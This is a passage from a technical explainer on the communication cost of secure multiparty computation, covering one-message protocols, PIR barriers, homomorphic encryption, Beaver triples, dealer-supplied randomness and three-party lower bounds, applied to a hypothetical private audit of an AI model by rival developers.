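Sums can be computed secretly with little communication because of their structure. To study how much communication secrecy requires for an arbitrary function, Feige, Kilian and Naor introduced a minimal version of the three-party problem in 1994. A and B share a random string that C doesn't know. Each sends C a single message, and from the two messages C must learn the result and nothing else.

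Any function has a protocol of this kind. If B's input is k bits long, A can list the result for each of B's 2^k possible inputs, then use the shared random string to choose how many places to shift the list and which entries to flip. B tells C where the entry for B's input is in the shifted list and whether A flipped it. C can then read that entry, but the rest of the list looks random.

The drawback is the length of the list. For B's 20 megabytes of prompts, A would have to send 2^160,000,000 bits for each yes-or-no result. *The Communication Complexity of Private Simultaneous Messages, Revisited* (Applebaum, Holenstein and colleagues, 2018) cites a better general method, but it needs about 2^(k/2) bits when both inputs are k bits long, which is still far too many to send. Functions that a computer can evaluate with very little memory have protocols that need far fewer bits.

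The lower bound is much smaller. Without secrecy, A and B can send C their inputs, for a total of 2k bits. Feige and colleagues argued that for almost all functions with a yes-or-no result, secrecy raises the total to at least about 3k bits. Data and colleagues quote the bound as 3k − 4. More than twenty years later, Applebaum and colleagues found a gap in the proof. They constructed a function that meets all the proof's conditions but has a private protocol that uses only a few bits more than 2k. They repaired the argument with stricter conditions, and the bound for almost all functions is now 3k − 2 log k, minus a constant.

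The idea of the proof is to count the pairs of messages that C might receive:

1. Fix the random string. As the inputs vary, A and B can produce about 2^(2k) different pairs of messages. Another random string gives another set of the same size.
2. Where two such sets overlap, C cannot tell which string A and B used. The function must therefore give the same pattern of results on two different blocks of inputs.
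3. A typical function has no two matching blocks much larger than 2^k entries, so the overlaps are small.
4. Sets of 2^(2k) pairs that overlap in only about 2^k places need a total of about 2^(3k) possible pairs to spread over, and it takes 3k bits to specify one of those.

If A and B each had an input of 20 megabytes, they would send 40 megabytes without secrecy and, for almost all functions, at least 60 megabytes with perfect security. If the developers accept a one-in-a-trillion chance of a leak or an error, the lower bound that Applebaum and colleagues prove drops to 40 megabytes plus about five bytes. The developers may need to send more than that, but nobody has shown that they do.

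The audit may not be among "almost all functions" either. Most functions are tables of random results with no pattern, unlike a language model graded on a list of prompts. Applebaum and colleagues showed that some functions with circuits of reasonable size also need about 3k bits. Their bound also depends on A and B sending one message each. Bounds for three developers who may talk back and forth did not appear until 2014.

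### Why stronger bounds are hard to prove

An increase from 2k to 3k is negligible compared with the 1.2 × 10^20 bytes that developers would send if they ran the audit one multiplication at a time. Cryptographers have not proved a lower bound close to that figure, and there are good reasons why.

For a fixed number of parties, the communication in the 1988 protocols is proportional to the number of gates, so a function with a small circuit can be computed with little communication. Proving that three parties must send more than any constant multiple of the input size to compute a specific function would therefore prove that the function has no circuit of size proportional to its input. Complexity theorists have tried for decades to find a specific function that provably has no such circuit, which Data and colleagues call "a notoriously hard problem". They add that Kushilevitz and colleagues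 found a similar link for randomness, because functions with circuits of that size need only a constant number of random bits against one snoop.

This obstacle applies only to specific functions. It is easy to show that most functions need enormous circuits, because there are far more functions than small circuits. But it is difficult to prove even that most functions need a great deal of communication to compute privately, and in 2004 Ishai and Kushilevitz explained why in *On the Hardness of Information-Theoretic Multiparty Computation*.

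Their explanation uses private information retrieval (PIR), which lets a user read one entry of a database without the database's operators learning which. Unconditional PIR can use less communication than downloading the whole database only if at least two servers hold identical copies. In a simple version, the user sends one server a random list of positions, and sends the other the same list with the wanted position added, or removed if it was already there. Each list is random on its own, so neither server alone learns which entry the user wants. Each server returns the XOR of the entries on its list, and the XOR of the two answers is the wanted entry.

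Sending those lists takes N bits, where N is the number of entries in the database. Better protocols need far fewer, but in 2004 the best ones for a fixed number of servers still needed a number of bits that grew as a fixed power of N, while the best general lower bound grew only logarithmically. PIR protocols have improved since then, but the gap remains.

Ishai and Kushilevitz showed that cheap PIR would make every function cheap to compute privately. If PIR works with two servers, for example, A and B can compute any function of two k-bit inputs with the help of nine other parties, in three groups of three:

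1. All parties write the function as a table, with a row for each possible input of A and a column for each possible input of B. The table is public, and the result is the entry where A's row meets B's column.
2. A makes up three PIR queries for its row and sends one to each group. The three helpers in a group all get the same query.
3. The helpers don't know B's column, so each works out the answer to A's query for every column. The helpers in a group now hold three identical lists of answers.
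4. B uses PIR to read the answer for its own column from each group's list.
5. B passes the three answers to A, who combines them into the result.

Each helper sees one query from A and one from B, and neither query reveals anything. A and B must also not learn other entries of the table. Two servers would be enough for ordinary PIR, and the third provides this extra protection, with a negligible leak.

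The table has 2^k rows, so if PIR took only a fixed power of log N bits, the whole protocol would take a fixed power of k bits, however complicated the function. A proof that some functions need more than any fixed power of k bits would therefore rule out such PIR for any fixed number of servers. Ishai and Kushilevitz also link this problem to locally decodable codes, which store data so that a reader can recover any single bit from a few symbols, even if some symbols are corrupt. Strong lower bounds for private computation would imply strong lower bounds on the length of these codes, which researchers have also struggled to prove.

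Proving that low-communication protocols exist is hard for the same reason. If every function had one, PIR would need little communication too. A PIR user can split the position i into two random numbers that add up to i, and give one to each of two servers. The servers then run an MPC protocol that looks up the entry at the sum of their numbers and masks it with random bits that only the user can remove. The database is part of the function, so the inputs are only about log N bits long.

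The helpers in these protocols do an impractical amount of computation. With A's model as the input, the table would have 2^(1.6 × 10^13) rows. But an unconditional lower bound on communication must hold even for honest developers with unlimited computing power, so such bounds are much harder to prove than an engineer might expect. Ishai and Kushilevitz also mention an older result by Beaver, Feigenbaum and colleagues, which keeps communication reasonable for every function if there are nearly as many parties as bits of input. A's model would require several hundred billion parties.

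### The barrier after the proofs of 2026

In November 2026, AI systems solved several famous problems about circuits. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP differs from VNP, a conjecture about the permanent of a square table of numbers. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* covered the proofs on 3 December. To compute the permanent, one picks a number from each row without using any column twice, multiplies them, and adds up the products for all possible ways of picking. According to the blog post *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), on Computational Complexity, Anthropic's paper shows that circuits made of additions and multiplications need more than any polynomial number of gates to compute the permanent.

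This does not remove the barrier, because the barrier concerns circuits that work on bits. Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (2026) explains that a circuit of additions and multiplications must produce the right formula whatever numbers go in, while an ordinary computer can manipulate 0s and 1s in any way and so has more room for shortcuts. Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) adds that the proofs exclude arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0. Bits follow that arithmetic under XOR and AND, and the permanent is easy to compute there.

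Bounds slightly above the input size have also long been known for circuits of this type. *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元, reports that for decades the best bound for the permanent of an m × m table, which has m² entries, had been of the order of m² log m. No comparable bound on communication followed from it.

None could have followed directly, because lower bounds on communication imply lower bounds on circuits, but not the reverse. Two other results from that week illustrate this. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, reports that OpenAI proved the exponent of matrix multiplication to be exactly 9/4. Leaving constant factors aside, multiplying two 10,000 × 10,000 matrices then takes at least about a billion operations, although each matrix has only 100 million entries. Yet three developers can multiply secret-shared matrices by resharing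 one total for each entry of the result, so their communication stays proportional to the number of entries.

OpenAI also proved that the Fourier transform, a standard operation in signal processing, needs more gates than it has inputs, even when the gates can add numbers and multiply them by constants. Parties can do both operations locally on their shares, so computing the Fourier transform of a shared input requires no communication.

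PIR and locally decodable codes seem to have attracted less attention from the AI companies. A catalogue of OpenAI's October release, the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science, and none of their titles mentions PIR, locally decodable codes or secure computation.

The next candidate is P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Aaronson now feels that a proof that P and NP differ "is not far". Lance Fortnow disagrees, and advises readers not to expect AI to settle the question soon in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity. If the proof came through circuits on bits, a strong communication bound for the functions it covers would no longer require a breakthrough about circuits first, but someone would still have to prove the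 communication bound.

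## 2009 to 2013: encrypted computation and randomness dealt in advance

By 2004, communication grew with the number of gates in every general protocol that a real computer could run, though nobody had proved that secrecy requires this. Two later techniques avoid that growth. With fully homomorphic encryption (FHE), the developers send little more than the prompts, but they lose unconditional secrecy. Randomness that a dealer hands out in advance keeps the secrecy unconditional, but rivals have to find a dealer they can trust.

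### Running a model on encrypted prompts

Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) lets someone compute on encrypted data without decrypting it. Craig Gentry published the first such scheme in 2009. In the audit, B encrypts its prompts and sends them to A. A runs its model on them, grades the encrypted answers and obtains an encrypted score that only B can decrypt. This keeps the prompts hidden from A and the weights on A's servers.

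C should learn the score but B should not, so A hides the score before sending it back to B. If the score is 9,412, A can add a random number, such as 3,000, modulo 10,001 while the score is still encrypted. B decrypts the result, 2,411, and sends it to C. A tells C the random number, and C subtracts it modulo 10,001 to recover the score. C never holds any shares that it could sell to A or B.

A toy scheme for single bits shows how to compute on encrypted data. B picks a secret odd number, say 1,001. To encrypt a bit, B adds to it a small random even number and a random multiple of 1,001. To decrypt, B divides by 1,001 and checks whether the remainder is odd (1) or even (0).

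| | Number that A sees | Remainder | Decrypted bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bit | 52,059 | 7 | 1 |
| Second bit | 38,049 | 11 | 1 |
| Sum | 90,108 | 18 | 0 |
| Product | 1,980,792,891 | 77 | 1 |

A can add and multiply the large numbers without knowing 1,001. The sum decrypts to the XOR of the two bits, and the product decrypts to their AND. A can build any function from these two operations.

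The remainders grow, however. If A multiplies the product by itself, the result should still decrypt to 1. But 77 × 77 is 5,929, which is more than 1,001 and leaves a remainder of 924, so B gets a 0. Practical schemes have the same problem. *A Note on Low-Communication Secure Multiparty Computation via Circuit Depth-Reduction*, by Charbit, Couteau and colleagues, explains that this noise typically adds up with each addition and multiplies with each multiplication, until decryption fails.

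Gentry's solution is called bootstrapping. B gives A an encrypted copy of the secret key, and A uses it to run the decryption procedure on a noisy value without seeing the result. This produces a new encryption of the same value with low noise. A can repeat this as often as necessary, so the circuit can be any size.

Hoover, Persiano and Yeo (2026), in *On the (Quantum) Communication Complexity of Secure MPC from a Random Oracle*, state that the parties need nearly the same amount of communication as they would without secrecy. B sends its 20 megabytes of prompts, some overhead for the encryption, and the encrypted key. A returns one encrypted score. If A's model were ten times as large, the developers would send no more data, whereas the traffic of the 1988 protocol would grow tenfold. However, A does all the work, and computing on encrypted data is much slower than computing on unencrypted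 data. In 2012 Damgård and colleagues called the approach theoretically appealing but not competitive in practice.

The secrecy of most schemes depends on the difficulty of a problem called learning with errors (LWE). Someone picks secret numbers x, y and so on, and publishes many equations such as 3x + 5y ≈ 2, each off by a small random amount. School algebra would solve the equations if they were exact, but nobody knows an efficient way to solve them with the errors and hundreds of unknowns. Bootstrapping also assumes circular security, meaning that B can safely publish its key encrypted under that same key. Couteau (2019) remarks in *A Note on the Communication Complexity of Multiparty Computation* that LWE alone is enough if the parties let communication grow with the depth of the circuit, which is the length of the longest chain of gates where each needs the previous one's output. That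 chain is long for a model that writes 1,000 tokens one after another.

FHE protects A's weights better than B's prompts. B receives a single encrypted score, and if A adds enough noise to hide any traces of the weights, B can learn nothing else from it even with unlimited computing power. But B's encrypted prompts remain on A's disks for as long as A keeps them, and anyone who learns to solve LWE in 2046 can read them. The prompts should have the stronger protection, since some of them may need to stay secret for longer than the weights.

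FHE alone also does not prevent active cheating. A could ignore the prompts and return an encrypted 10,000. It could also return an encrypted 1 if any prompt mentions nerve agents and an encrypted 0 otherwise, then learn which from the score C publishes. To prevent this, A would have to prove that it ran the agreed function, which adds computation.

### Beaver triples

Beaver found a way for A and B to multiply secret numbers with help from a dealer that never sees those numbers. Before the audit, the dealer picks two random numbers a and b and computes c = a × b. The dealer then splits each of the three into two random parts that add up to it, and gives one part to A and the other to B. Related random values like these are called correlated randomness, and handing them out before the inputs are known is called preprocessing.

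This example again uses arithmetic modulo 7. A's parameter x is 2 and B's number y is 3, and the developers have already split both numbers between them in the same way.

| | Value | A's part | B's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| y | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| a | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| b | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| c = a × b | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| x − a | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| y − b | 6 | 2 | 4 |

A and B tell each other their parts of the last two rows, so both learn that x − a is 4 and y − b is 6. This reveals nothing about x and y, because neither developer knows a or b. The product then follows from the identity

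xy = c + (x − a)b + (y − b)a + (x − a)(y − b) = c + 4b + 6a + 24.

Each developer applies the formula to its own parts, and only A adds the 24. A gets 2 + 24 + 6 + 24 = 56, which is 0 modulo 7. B gets 4 + 20 + 24 = 48, which is 6 modulo 7. The two parts add up to 6, the right answer, and the developers can use them in later steps of the computation.

Each multiplication requires sending four numbers and uses up one triple. A must not hide two different secrets with the same a, just as it must not reuse its random number for the incident counts. It can safely reuse a when multiplying the same weight again, though, because B then sees the same masked number as before. So A needs to send its masked model only once, which takes 2 terabytes. But the developers must also exchange masked values at every layer of the model for every token, so the communication still grows with the computation.

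### One-time truth tables

*On the Power of Correlated Randomness in Secure Computation* (Ishai, Kushilevitz and colleagues, 2013) eliminated that growth by using a table of all possible results, which the dealer shifts by secret amounts and splits in two.

Suppose A and B again want to know whether both would agree to pause training. A answers no (0) and B answers yes (1). The dealer picks a random bit for each of them, here 1 for A and 0 for B, and shifts the rows of the AND table by A's bit and the columns by B's. It then gives A a second table, filled with random bits, and gives B the XOR of that table and the shifted one.

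| Row, column | Shifted AND table | A's table | B's table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

1. A adds its random bit to its answer modulo 2 and announces the result, 0 + 1 = 1. This selects row 1.
2. B does the same and announces 1 + 0 = 1, which selects column 1. It also announces its own entry at that position, 1.
3. A announces its entry there, which is also 1. The XOR of the two entries is 0, so at least one developer said no.

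A cannot work out B's answer from the messages, because B's announcement of 1 could mean a yes with random bit 0 or a no with random bit 1, and only B and the dealer know the bit. Without a dealer, A could have worked out the answer.

If B cheats actively, it could flip its entry and so flip the result. The dealer can guard against this by giving each entry a tag that B could forge only by luck. If only one developer learns the result, a variant of the protocol gives perfect security even against active cheating. Ishai and colleagues prove that such security is impossible in general if both developers learn the result, even for a function as simple as the XOR of two bits.

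For the audit, A would send its shifted input of 2 terabytes and B its shifted input of 20 megabytes, and the score would take a few more bytes. But the table must have an entry for every possible combination of model and prompts. Even if the inputs totaled just 33 bytes, the table would have roughly as many entries as there are atoms in the observable universe.

A better protocol might need a smaller table, but Ishai and colleagues give evidence that some functions need a huge amount of dealt randomness whatever the protocol. If a modest amount were enough for every function, private information retrieval would be possible with far less communication than any known method uses. The difficulty of reducing that communication is also an obstacle to better bounds for protocols without a dealer.

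Some useful functions need much less. For example, Ishai and colleagues have an efficient protocol for finding the elements that two lists share, with a negligible chance of error. B could use it to find out which of its prompts appear word for word in A's training data, and A would learn nothing. The result would be reliable only if A entered its real training data.

They also proved that, with unconditional secrecy, each party's communication must grow at least in proportion to its input for most functions, even if the output is short and a dealer helps. A has to send its messages without learning B's prompts, so those messages must carry enough information about the model to give the right result for any prompts B might have entered. In the full audit, even with an ideal dealer, A must therefore generally send about as much data as its whole model contains, whereas with FHE it sends one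 encrypted number.

### Communicating less than the circuit size

Couteau worked out a compromise between using a triple for every multiplication and using one impossibly large table for the whole computation. It applies to layered circuits, where each gate takes its inputs only from the layer just before it. A gate has two inputs, so its value depends on at most four values two layers back and eight values three layers back. If the values are bits, a table of 256 entries is enough to find the gate's value from those eight. The developers then exchange masked values only at every third layer, which cuts communication to about a third.

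Longer jumps save more communication, but the tables soon become enormous, and six layers already require 2^64 entries. Couteau therefore jumps about log log s layers at a time in a circuit with s gates, which keeps the dealt randomness within a fixed power of s and reduces communication to the order of s/log log s. Couteau presented this as the first general protocol with a dealer and unconditional secrecy to use less communication than the circuit size for a large class of circuits.

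The audit has about 10^19 multiplications, and log log of that number is about 6. A sixfold saving would help, but not enough to make an impractical protocol practical. Language models also have connections that skip layers, so the developers would first have to add gates that only pass values along.

Charbit and colleagues removed the restriction to layered circuits. They find a set of gates that breaks every long chain in the circuit, and the parties communicate only at those gates. The set never needs more than two thirds of the gates, and more local computation can bring the fraction close to two fifths.

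Developers who accept computational secrecy can cut communication further without FHE by using homomorphic secret sharing, which lets each party compute on its own shares for several layers without sending anything. Charbit and colleagues list versions that rest on LWE and others that rest on older assumptions, such as the one behind Diffie-Hellman key exchange, which a large quantum computer would break. *Sublinear-Communication Layered MPC from HSS* (Acharya, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) extends the technique to servers that join and leave during the computation, with only two or three online at each layer. This would suit an audit that takes months.

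None of these protocols gets below the size of the inputs. Hoover and colleagues proved in November 2026 that for some circuits not much larger than their inputs, adding an idealised hash function to the online phase does not help. Sending quantum states instead of bits does not help either, if the secrecy is to remain unconditional. Combining the hash function with quantum states can help, and Hoover and colleagues give a two-party protocol whose communication depends only on the shorter input. However, its running time doubles with every bit of that input, and B's prompts have 160 million bits.

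### Who could deal to rivals

A dealer has a much easier job than C had in the 1988 protocols, because it can finish before anyone enters a model or a prompt. A and B could watch it destroy its equipment before they begin the audit. But it needs a lot of equipment, because preparing the triples for a language model takes about as many multiplications as running the model.

A dishonest dealer learns nothing unless it sees the parties' messages, either by listening in or because one party forwards them. In the example above, B saw that x − a was 4. A dealer who remembers that a was 5 can add the two and get 9, which is 2 modulo 7, A's secret parameter. B and the dealer could recover the whole model by doing this for every weight, and A and the dealer could recover all the prompts in the same way. Ishai and colleagues therefore treat a dealer and two parties as equivalent to three servers of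 which at most one is corrupt.

The dealer could also falsify the score by dealing triples in which c is not a × b. Damgård and colleagues have the parties test each triple by sacrificing a second one. After receiving the triples, the parties choose a random number t and compute a combination of the two triples that is zero if both are correct. If the errors in c are e in the first triple and e' in the second, the result is te − e', so the dealer would have to guess t to pass the test with a false triple. With 64-bit numbers, the chance of guessing correctly is about 1 in 2^64.

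No such test can detect a dealer who deals correct triples but keeps a copy, or one who generates the triples from a short seed that B also knows.

One remedy is to get randomness from several dealers. Ishai and colleagues describe an arrangement in which secrecy holds as long as no more than a set number of dealers are corrupt, and the dealers need not know of each other. American and Chinese developers could each nominate one dealer and agree on a third from a neutral country. If only part of the randomness leaks, the parties may be able to extract a smaller secret supply from it, and *Secure Computation from Leaky Correlated Randomness* works out how much leakage one common type of randomness can withstand.

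The developers could also do without a dealer by producing the triples themselves under encryption, as Damgård and colleagues proposed. Each triple needs only one multiplication, so a simple form of homomorphic encryption without bootstrapping is enough. In their test with three parties, preparing a multiplication took about 13 milliseconds and carrying it out took 0.05 milliseconds. Papers often describe the online phase of such protocols as unconditionally secure, which is true but misleading for developers who worry about secrecy decades from now. If B records everything and breaks the encryption twenty years later, it will learn a, add it to the recorded x − a, and have A's weights. Hoover and colleagues note that all such protocols without an honest majority need either a computational assumption or a trusted setup for the preprocessing.

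Encryption can also make a dealer's deliveries smaller. Hoover and colleagues describe two parties who each hold a long list of bits and want the sum of the products of corresponding bits. A third party sends each of them a short seed and one extra bit, and they expand the seeds into masks as long as their lists. *On Compressing Linearly Shared Correlations* (Couteau, Koch and colleagues, 2026) studies how to compress other types of correlated randomness. Expanded seeds give only computational secrecy, so this way of saving disk space suits only developers who have already given up on unconditional secrecy.

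### Is unconditional secrecy worth having?

The case for it strengthened in 2026, when AI systems began to find weaknesses in published cryptography. In July, Anthropic's model Mythos Preview found an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme that NIST, the American standards institute, was considering. HAWK relies on lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions, and the model found an extra symmetry in HAWK's lattice. According to The Hacker News (2026), two researchers had already shown that such a symmetry would roughly halve the dimension of the problem an attacker has to solve, but they did not think this affected HAWK.

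LWE is also a lattice problem. On 30 November, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for versions of it with extra algebraic structure. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reports that three independent researchers confirmed the attack. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the attack does not break any encryption in use. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, estimates that the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations even against the smallest versions of NIST's current standards.

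Homomorphic encryption may be more vulnerable to the attack than those standards are. CIRG explains that the attack improves relative to older ones as the individual structured blocks get larger. The standards keep each block at size 256 and add more blocks for more security. Homomorphic schemes usually have one very large block instead, and the scheme that Damgård and colleagues used packs about 12,000 numbers into its block. CIRG's estimate of the resources the attack needs does not cover such schemes, and the paper predicts that somebody will improve the attack soon.

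Ordinary computers also pose a threat. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), which ChatGPT wrote with a lot of prompting from the cryptographer Nigel Smart, derives an attack whose running time grows more slowly than exponentially. It too is far from practical.

B could respond by choosing a homomorphic scheme without the extra structure, but messages would be larger and computation even slower. CIRG reports that Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, and that some of its results strengthen the theory behind them.

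AI also finds more ordinary errors. Naskrecki (2026), in *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, let AI agents search for flaws in published schemes, and eight schemes did not deliver what their designers had promised at the stated parameters. One was a commitment scheme, the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope, that its user could open to reveal any message. In every case the flaw was in what the designers had built on the hard mathematical problem, not in the problem itself. Proofs about unconditional secrecy can also have gaps, as the 1994 proof about one-message protocols did.

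The first argument against unconditional secrecy is that the lines between the developers need one-time keys as long as all the traffic. The simplest protocol sends 1.2 × 10^20 bytes, so its keys would fill four million 30-terabyte disks. If adding up products before resharing cuts the traffic by a factor of 10,000, the keys would still fill 400 disks, plus more for the steps that are not sums of products. A dealer could deliver these keys along with the triples, as Ishai and colleagues point out, but someone would have to guard the disks until the audit is over.

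If the developers use ordinary encryption on the lines instead, they may be worse off than with FHE. An eavesdropper who records all the traffic and later breaks the encryption can reassemble A's shares and read the whole model. With FHE the weights never travel, so the eavesdropper gets only the prompts. The developers can reduce the risk of such a break by having couriers deliver short secret keys for a conventional cipher, because attacks on lattices don't apply to such ciphers.

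A thief also has easier ways to get the weights than recording an audit. The weights are stored on A's servers, where A's staff use them every day and ordinary encryption and passwords protect them.

For the weights, then, unconditional secrecy seems hardly worth the trouble, and FHE would be preferable if it were fast enough. The prompts are different because FHE requires B to give A encrypted copies, which A can keep and attack for decades. Most test questions will be worthless by then, so B could run those under FHE and use the unconditional protocol only for the few that would still be dangerous. If there are 100 of these, the traffic falls to about 120 terabytes by the same rough estimate, and a courier can carry the keys in a briefcase.

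## 2014 to 2016: how much three parties must send under perfect security

The lower bounds of the 1990s applied to sums and to protocols in which each party sends one message. *On the Communication Complexity of Secure Computation* (Data, Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran, 2018), first presented at a conference in 2014, gives bounds for any function of two inputs. These bounds hold however many messages the three parties exchange. A longer journal version followed in 2016.

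As in the audit, A and B have the inputs and only C learns the result. The bounds assume perfect security against one passively corrupt party, and the parties cannot get below them by computing many results together.

### What each line must carry

Let X be A's input, Y be B's input and Z be the result. H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X left for someone who knows Y. If the two inputs are independent, it equals H(X).

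The argument starts from the fact that the messages on A's two lines, taken together, must reveal A's whole input to anyone who could read both, even though C needs only a score. To see why, suppose that two different models could produce the same messages on A's lines.

1. Pick a list of prompts on which the two models get different scores.
2. A must learn nothing about the prompts, so the messages on its lines have to be equally likely whatever list B enters. The messages in question can therefore occur with this list and either model.
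3. B and C know nothing about the model except what those messages tell them. C would announce the same score for both models, and for one of them the score would be wrong.

The argument depends on keeping the prompts secret from A. Without that requirement, B could send A the prompts and A could send C the score, which reveals only a few bits about the model.

By the same reasoning, B's two lines must reveal B's whole input. This leads to a minimum for each line. B sees every message except those between A and C, and must not learn anything about the model from them. Yet all the messages together determine the model, so the A–C line has to supply everything about it that B doesn't know. C's position is similar. It may learn only the result from its own two lines, so the A–B line has to supply everything else about both inputs. Data and colleagues call these the naive bounds:

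- A–C line: at least H(X|Y) bits
- B–C line: at least H(Y|X) bits
- A–B line: at least H(X,Y|Z) bits

### Sharper bounds for AND

For example, suppose that A and B each answer yes or no to a proposal to pause training, and C learns only whether both said yes. If all four combinations of answers are equally likely, the naive bounds are 1 bit on each of C's lines and ¾ × log₂(3), or about 1.19 bits, on the A–B line. The A–B figure follows because the result is no three times out of four, and a no leaves three possible combinations.

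The best known protocol, by Feige, Kilian and Naor, uses more than that. A puts the numbers 0, 1 and 2 in a random order and tells B the order. A then sends C the first number for a yes and the second for a no. B sends C the first for a yes and the third for a no. If C receives the same number from both, both said yes. Otherwise it receives two different numbers, and all six possible pairs are equally likely no matter who said no. Each of C's lines carries one of three numbers, which takes log₂(3), or about 1.585, bits. The line between A and B carries one of six orders, which takes about 2.585 bits.

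Data and colleagues improved the naive bounds with a quantity called residual information. It is based on mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces the uncertainty about another. Residual information is the mutual information minus any part that comes from something both parties can name with certainty, such as a date that appears in the data of both. With AND, B's answer and the result are related because a result of yes means that B said yes, and their mutual information is 0.311 bits. None of this is subtracted, because a result of no is possible with either answer from B.

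B and C therefore finish the protocol with related data, and some messages must have created the relation. The messages between B and C cannot account for it, because B must not learn more from them about the result than its own answer reveals, and C must not learn more from them about B's answer than the result reveals. A must therefore send related messages to B and C. On the A–C line, this overlap takes up at least 0.311 bits, on top of the 1 bit that is new to B. The bound rises to 1.311 bits on each of C's lines and to 1.5 bits on the A–B line.

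The next improvement, distribution switching, relies on the fact that these figures depend on how likely each answer is, while the messages on any one line do not. A sees the messages on the A–C line, so they cannot depend on B's answer. C sees them too, so they must look the same for every pair of answers that leads to the same result. If B says no, the result is no whatever A says, so the messages cannot depend on A's answer either. One can therefore calculate the bound using whichever probabilities give the highest figure, even if the developers' actual answers never follow them.

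The table shows the probabilities that give the highest bound for the A–C line. In the middle column, A still says yes half the time. A zero stands for a probability as close to zero as one likes.

| A's and B's answers | Original | A's share of yes unchanged | All probabilities free |
|---|---|---|---|
| No, no | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| No, yes | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Yes, no | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Yes, yes | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
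| Bound in bits | 1.311 | 1.5 | 1.585 |

The last figure is log₂(3), which is exactly what the protocol uses. The B–C line has the same bound, so no protocol can send less on either of C's lines.

These two methods show only that the A–B line must carry at least log₂(3), or about 1.585, bits. They cannot prove a higher minimum, because a dealer who knew both answers could write suitable messages for all three lines using that many bits on each. A, B and C have a harder task because they must write their messages without knowing each other's answers.

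For example, a dealer could put a random bit on each line so that any two of the bits are independent but the XOR of all three is always 0. No protocol can do this. Somebody has to send the last bit, and that party doesn't know the bit on the line between the other two. Data and colleagues turned this into an inequality for any three parties who start with independent data:

I(A–C; B–C) ≥ I(A–C; B–C | A–B)

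Here I stands for mutual information, and A–C and so on for the messages on each line. The messages on two lines must share at least as much information before one reads the third line as they do afterwards. In the dealer's example the left side is 0 and the right side is 1, so the inequality fails. To prove the inequality, one checks that it holds before anyone sends a message and that no new message can break it, because a party writes each message knowing only its own two lines.

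This inequality raises the bound for the A–B line to 1.826 bits, which is more than the dealer needs but still well below the 2.585 bits the protocol uses.

### The remaining gap

Either the protocol sends up to 0.76 more bits than necessary on the A–B line, or the bound is too low. In *Secure Multi-Party Computation*, Rajan (2016) settled the question only for protocols in which A and B share a random value, each send C one message, and make no other random choices, by counting how many shared values they need.

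1. Take one shared value. Suppose that with this value, A sends the message a for a no, while B sends b for a no and b′ for a yes. The messages b and b′ must differ, or C could not work out the result when A says yes.
2. If A says no, the result is no whatever B says. C must not be able to tell the two cases apart, so the pair a and b′ must also occur when both say no.
3. With the first shared value, that case produces a and b. Some other shared value must therefore produce a and b′.
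4. So each message that A might send needs at least two shared values. The bound of log₂(3) means that A has at least three possible messages, which makes at least six shared values.

A similar argument about probabilities shows that the shared value must have an entropy of at least log₂(6), or 2.585 bits.

Letting A and B make further private random choices can reduce this, as Rajan showed with one function. A and B each hold 0, 1 or 2, and C learns the XOR of their numbers unless at least one of them is 2, in which case C learns only that at least one is 2. Protocols without private random choices need at least 3.90 bits on the A–B line, while one that uses them needs only 3.58.

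For AND, such choices don't help. *Communication and Randomness Lower Bounds for Secure Multiparty Computation* (Sridhar, 2019) shows that every way of using five or fewer shared values leads to a contradiction, so at least six are needed. Six values could still have an entropy below 2.585 bits if some were more likely than others, and Sridhar's entropy bound depends on details of the protocol. *Optimality of a Protocol by Feige-Kilian-Naor for Three-Party Secure Computation* (Pillai, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2019) concludes that the protocol is optimal in both its shared value and its two messages to C.

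However, that result also applies only to protocols with one message each. For developers who can talk back and forth, these results still leave the minimum anywhere between 1.826 and 2.585 bits. In practice, fractions of a bit matter only when the protocol runs billions of times, as it would in a gate-by-gate audit.

The gap is smaller when C is supposed to learn how many of the two said yes. The known protocol sends log₂(3) bits on every line. Data and colleagues proved that this is the minimum on C's lines and that the A–B line needs at least 1.5 bits. Rajan raised the A–B bound to log₂(3) for protocols with one message each.

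The gap almost disappears for equality tests, which are useful in an audit. Suppose A holds the fingerprint of the model it submitted, B holds the fingerprint of the model that customers use, and C should learn only whether they match. In Rajan's protocol, A picks two random numbers r and s, with r nonzero, and sends them to B. A and B then each multiply their own fingerprint by r, add s, and send the result to C.

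In arithmetic modulo 7, let r be 3 and s be 2. If both fingerprints are 4, C receives 0 twice. If A's is 4 and B's is 5, C receives 0 and 3. For any two different fingerprints, exactly one choice of r and s produces 0 and 3, so C learns only that the fingerprints differ. With 256-bit fingerprints, each of C's lines carries 256 bits and the A–B line carries 512. Rajan proved that no protocol with one message per line can use less. For fingerprints this long, the bounds of Data and colleagues are almost the same even when the developers can send messages back and forth. The AND protocol is the same test with three possible values, one for yes, one for A's no and one for B's no, so the values match only if both answers are yes.

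### Looking up one secret answer

Data and colleagues also found the exact minimum communication for remote oblivious transfer, a function that resembles a small audit. A holds a list of m strings, each k bits long, and B holds the position of one string in the list. C should receive that string and learn nothing about its position or the other strings.

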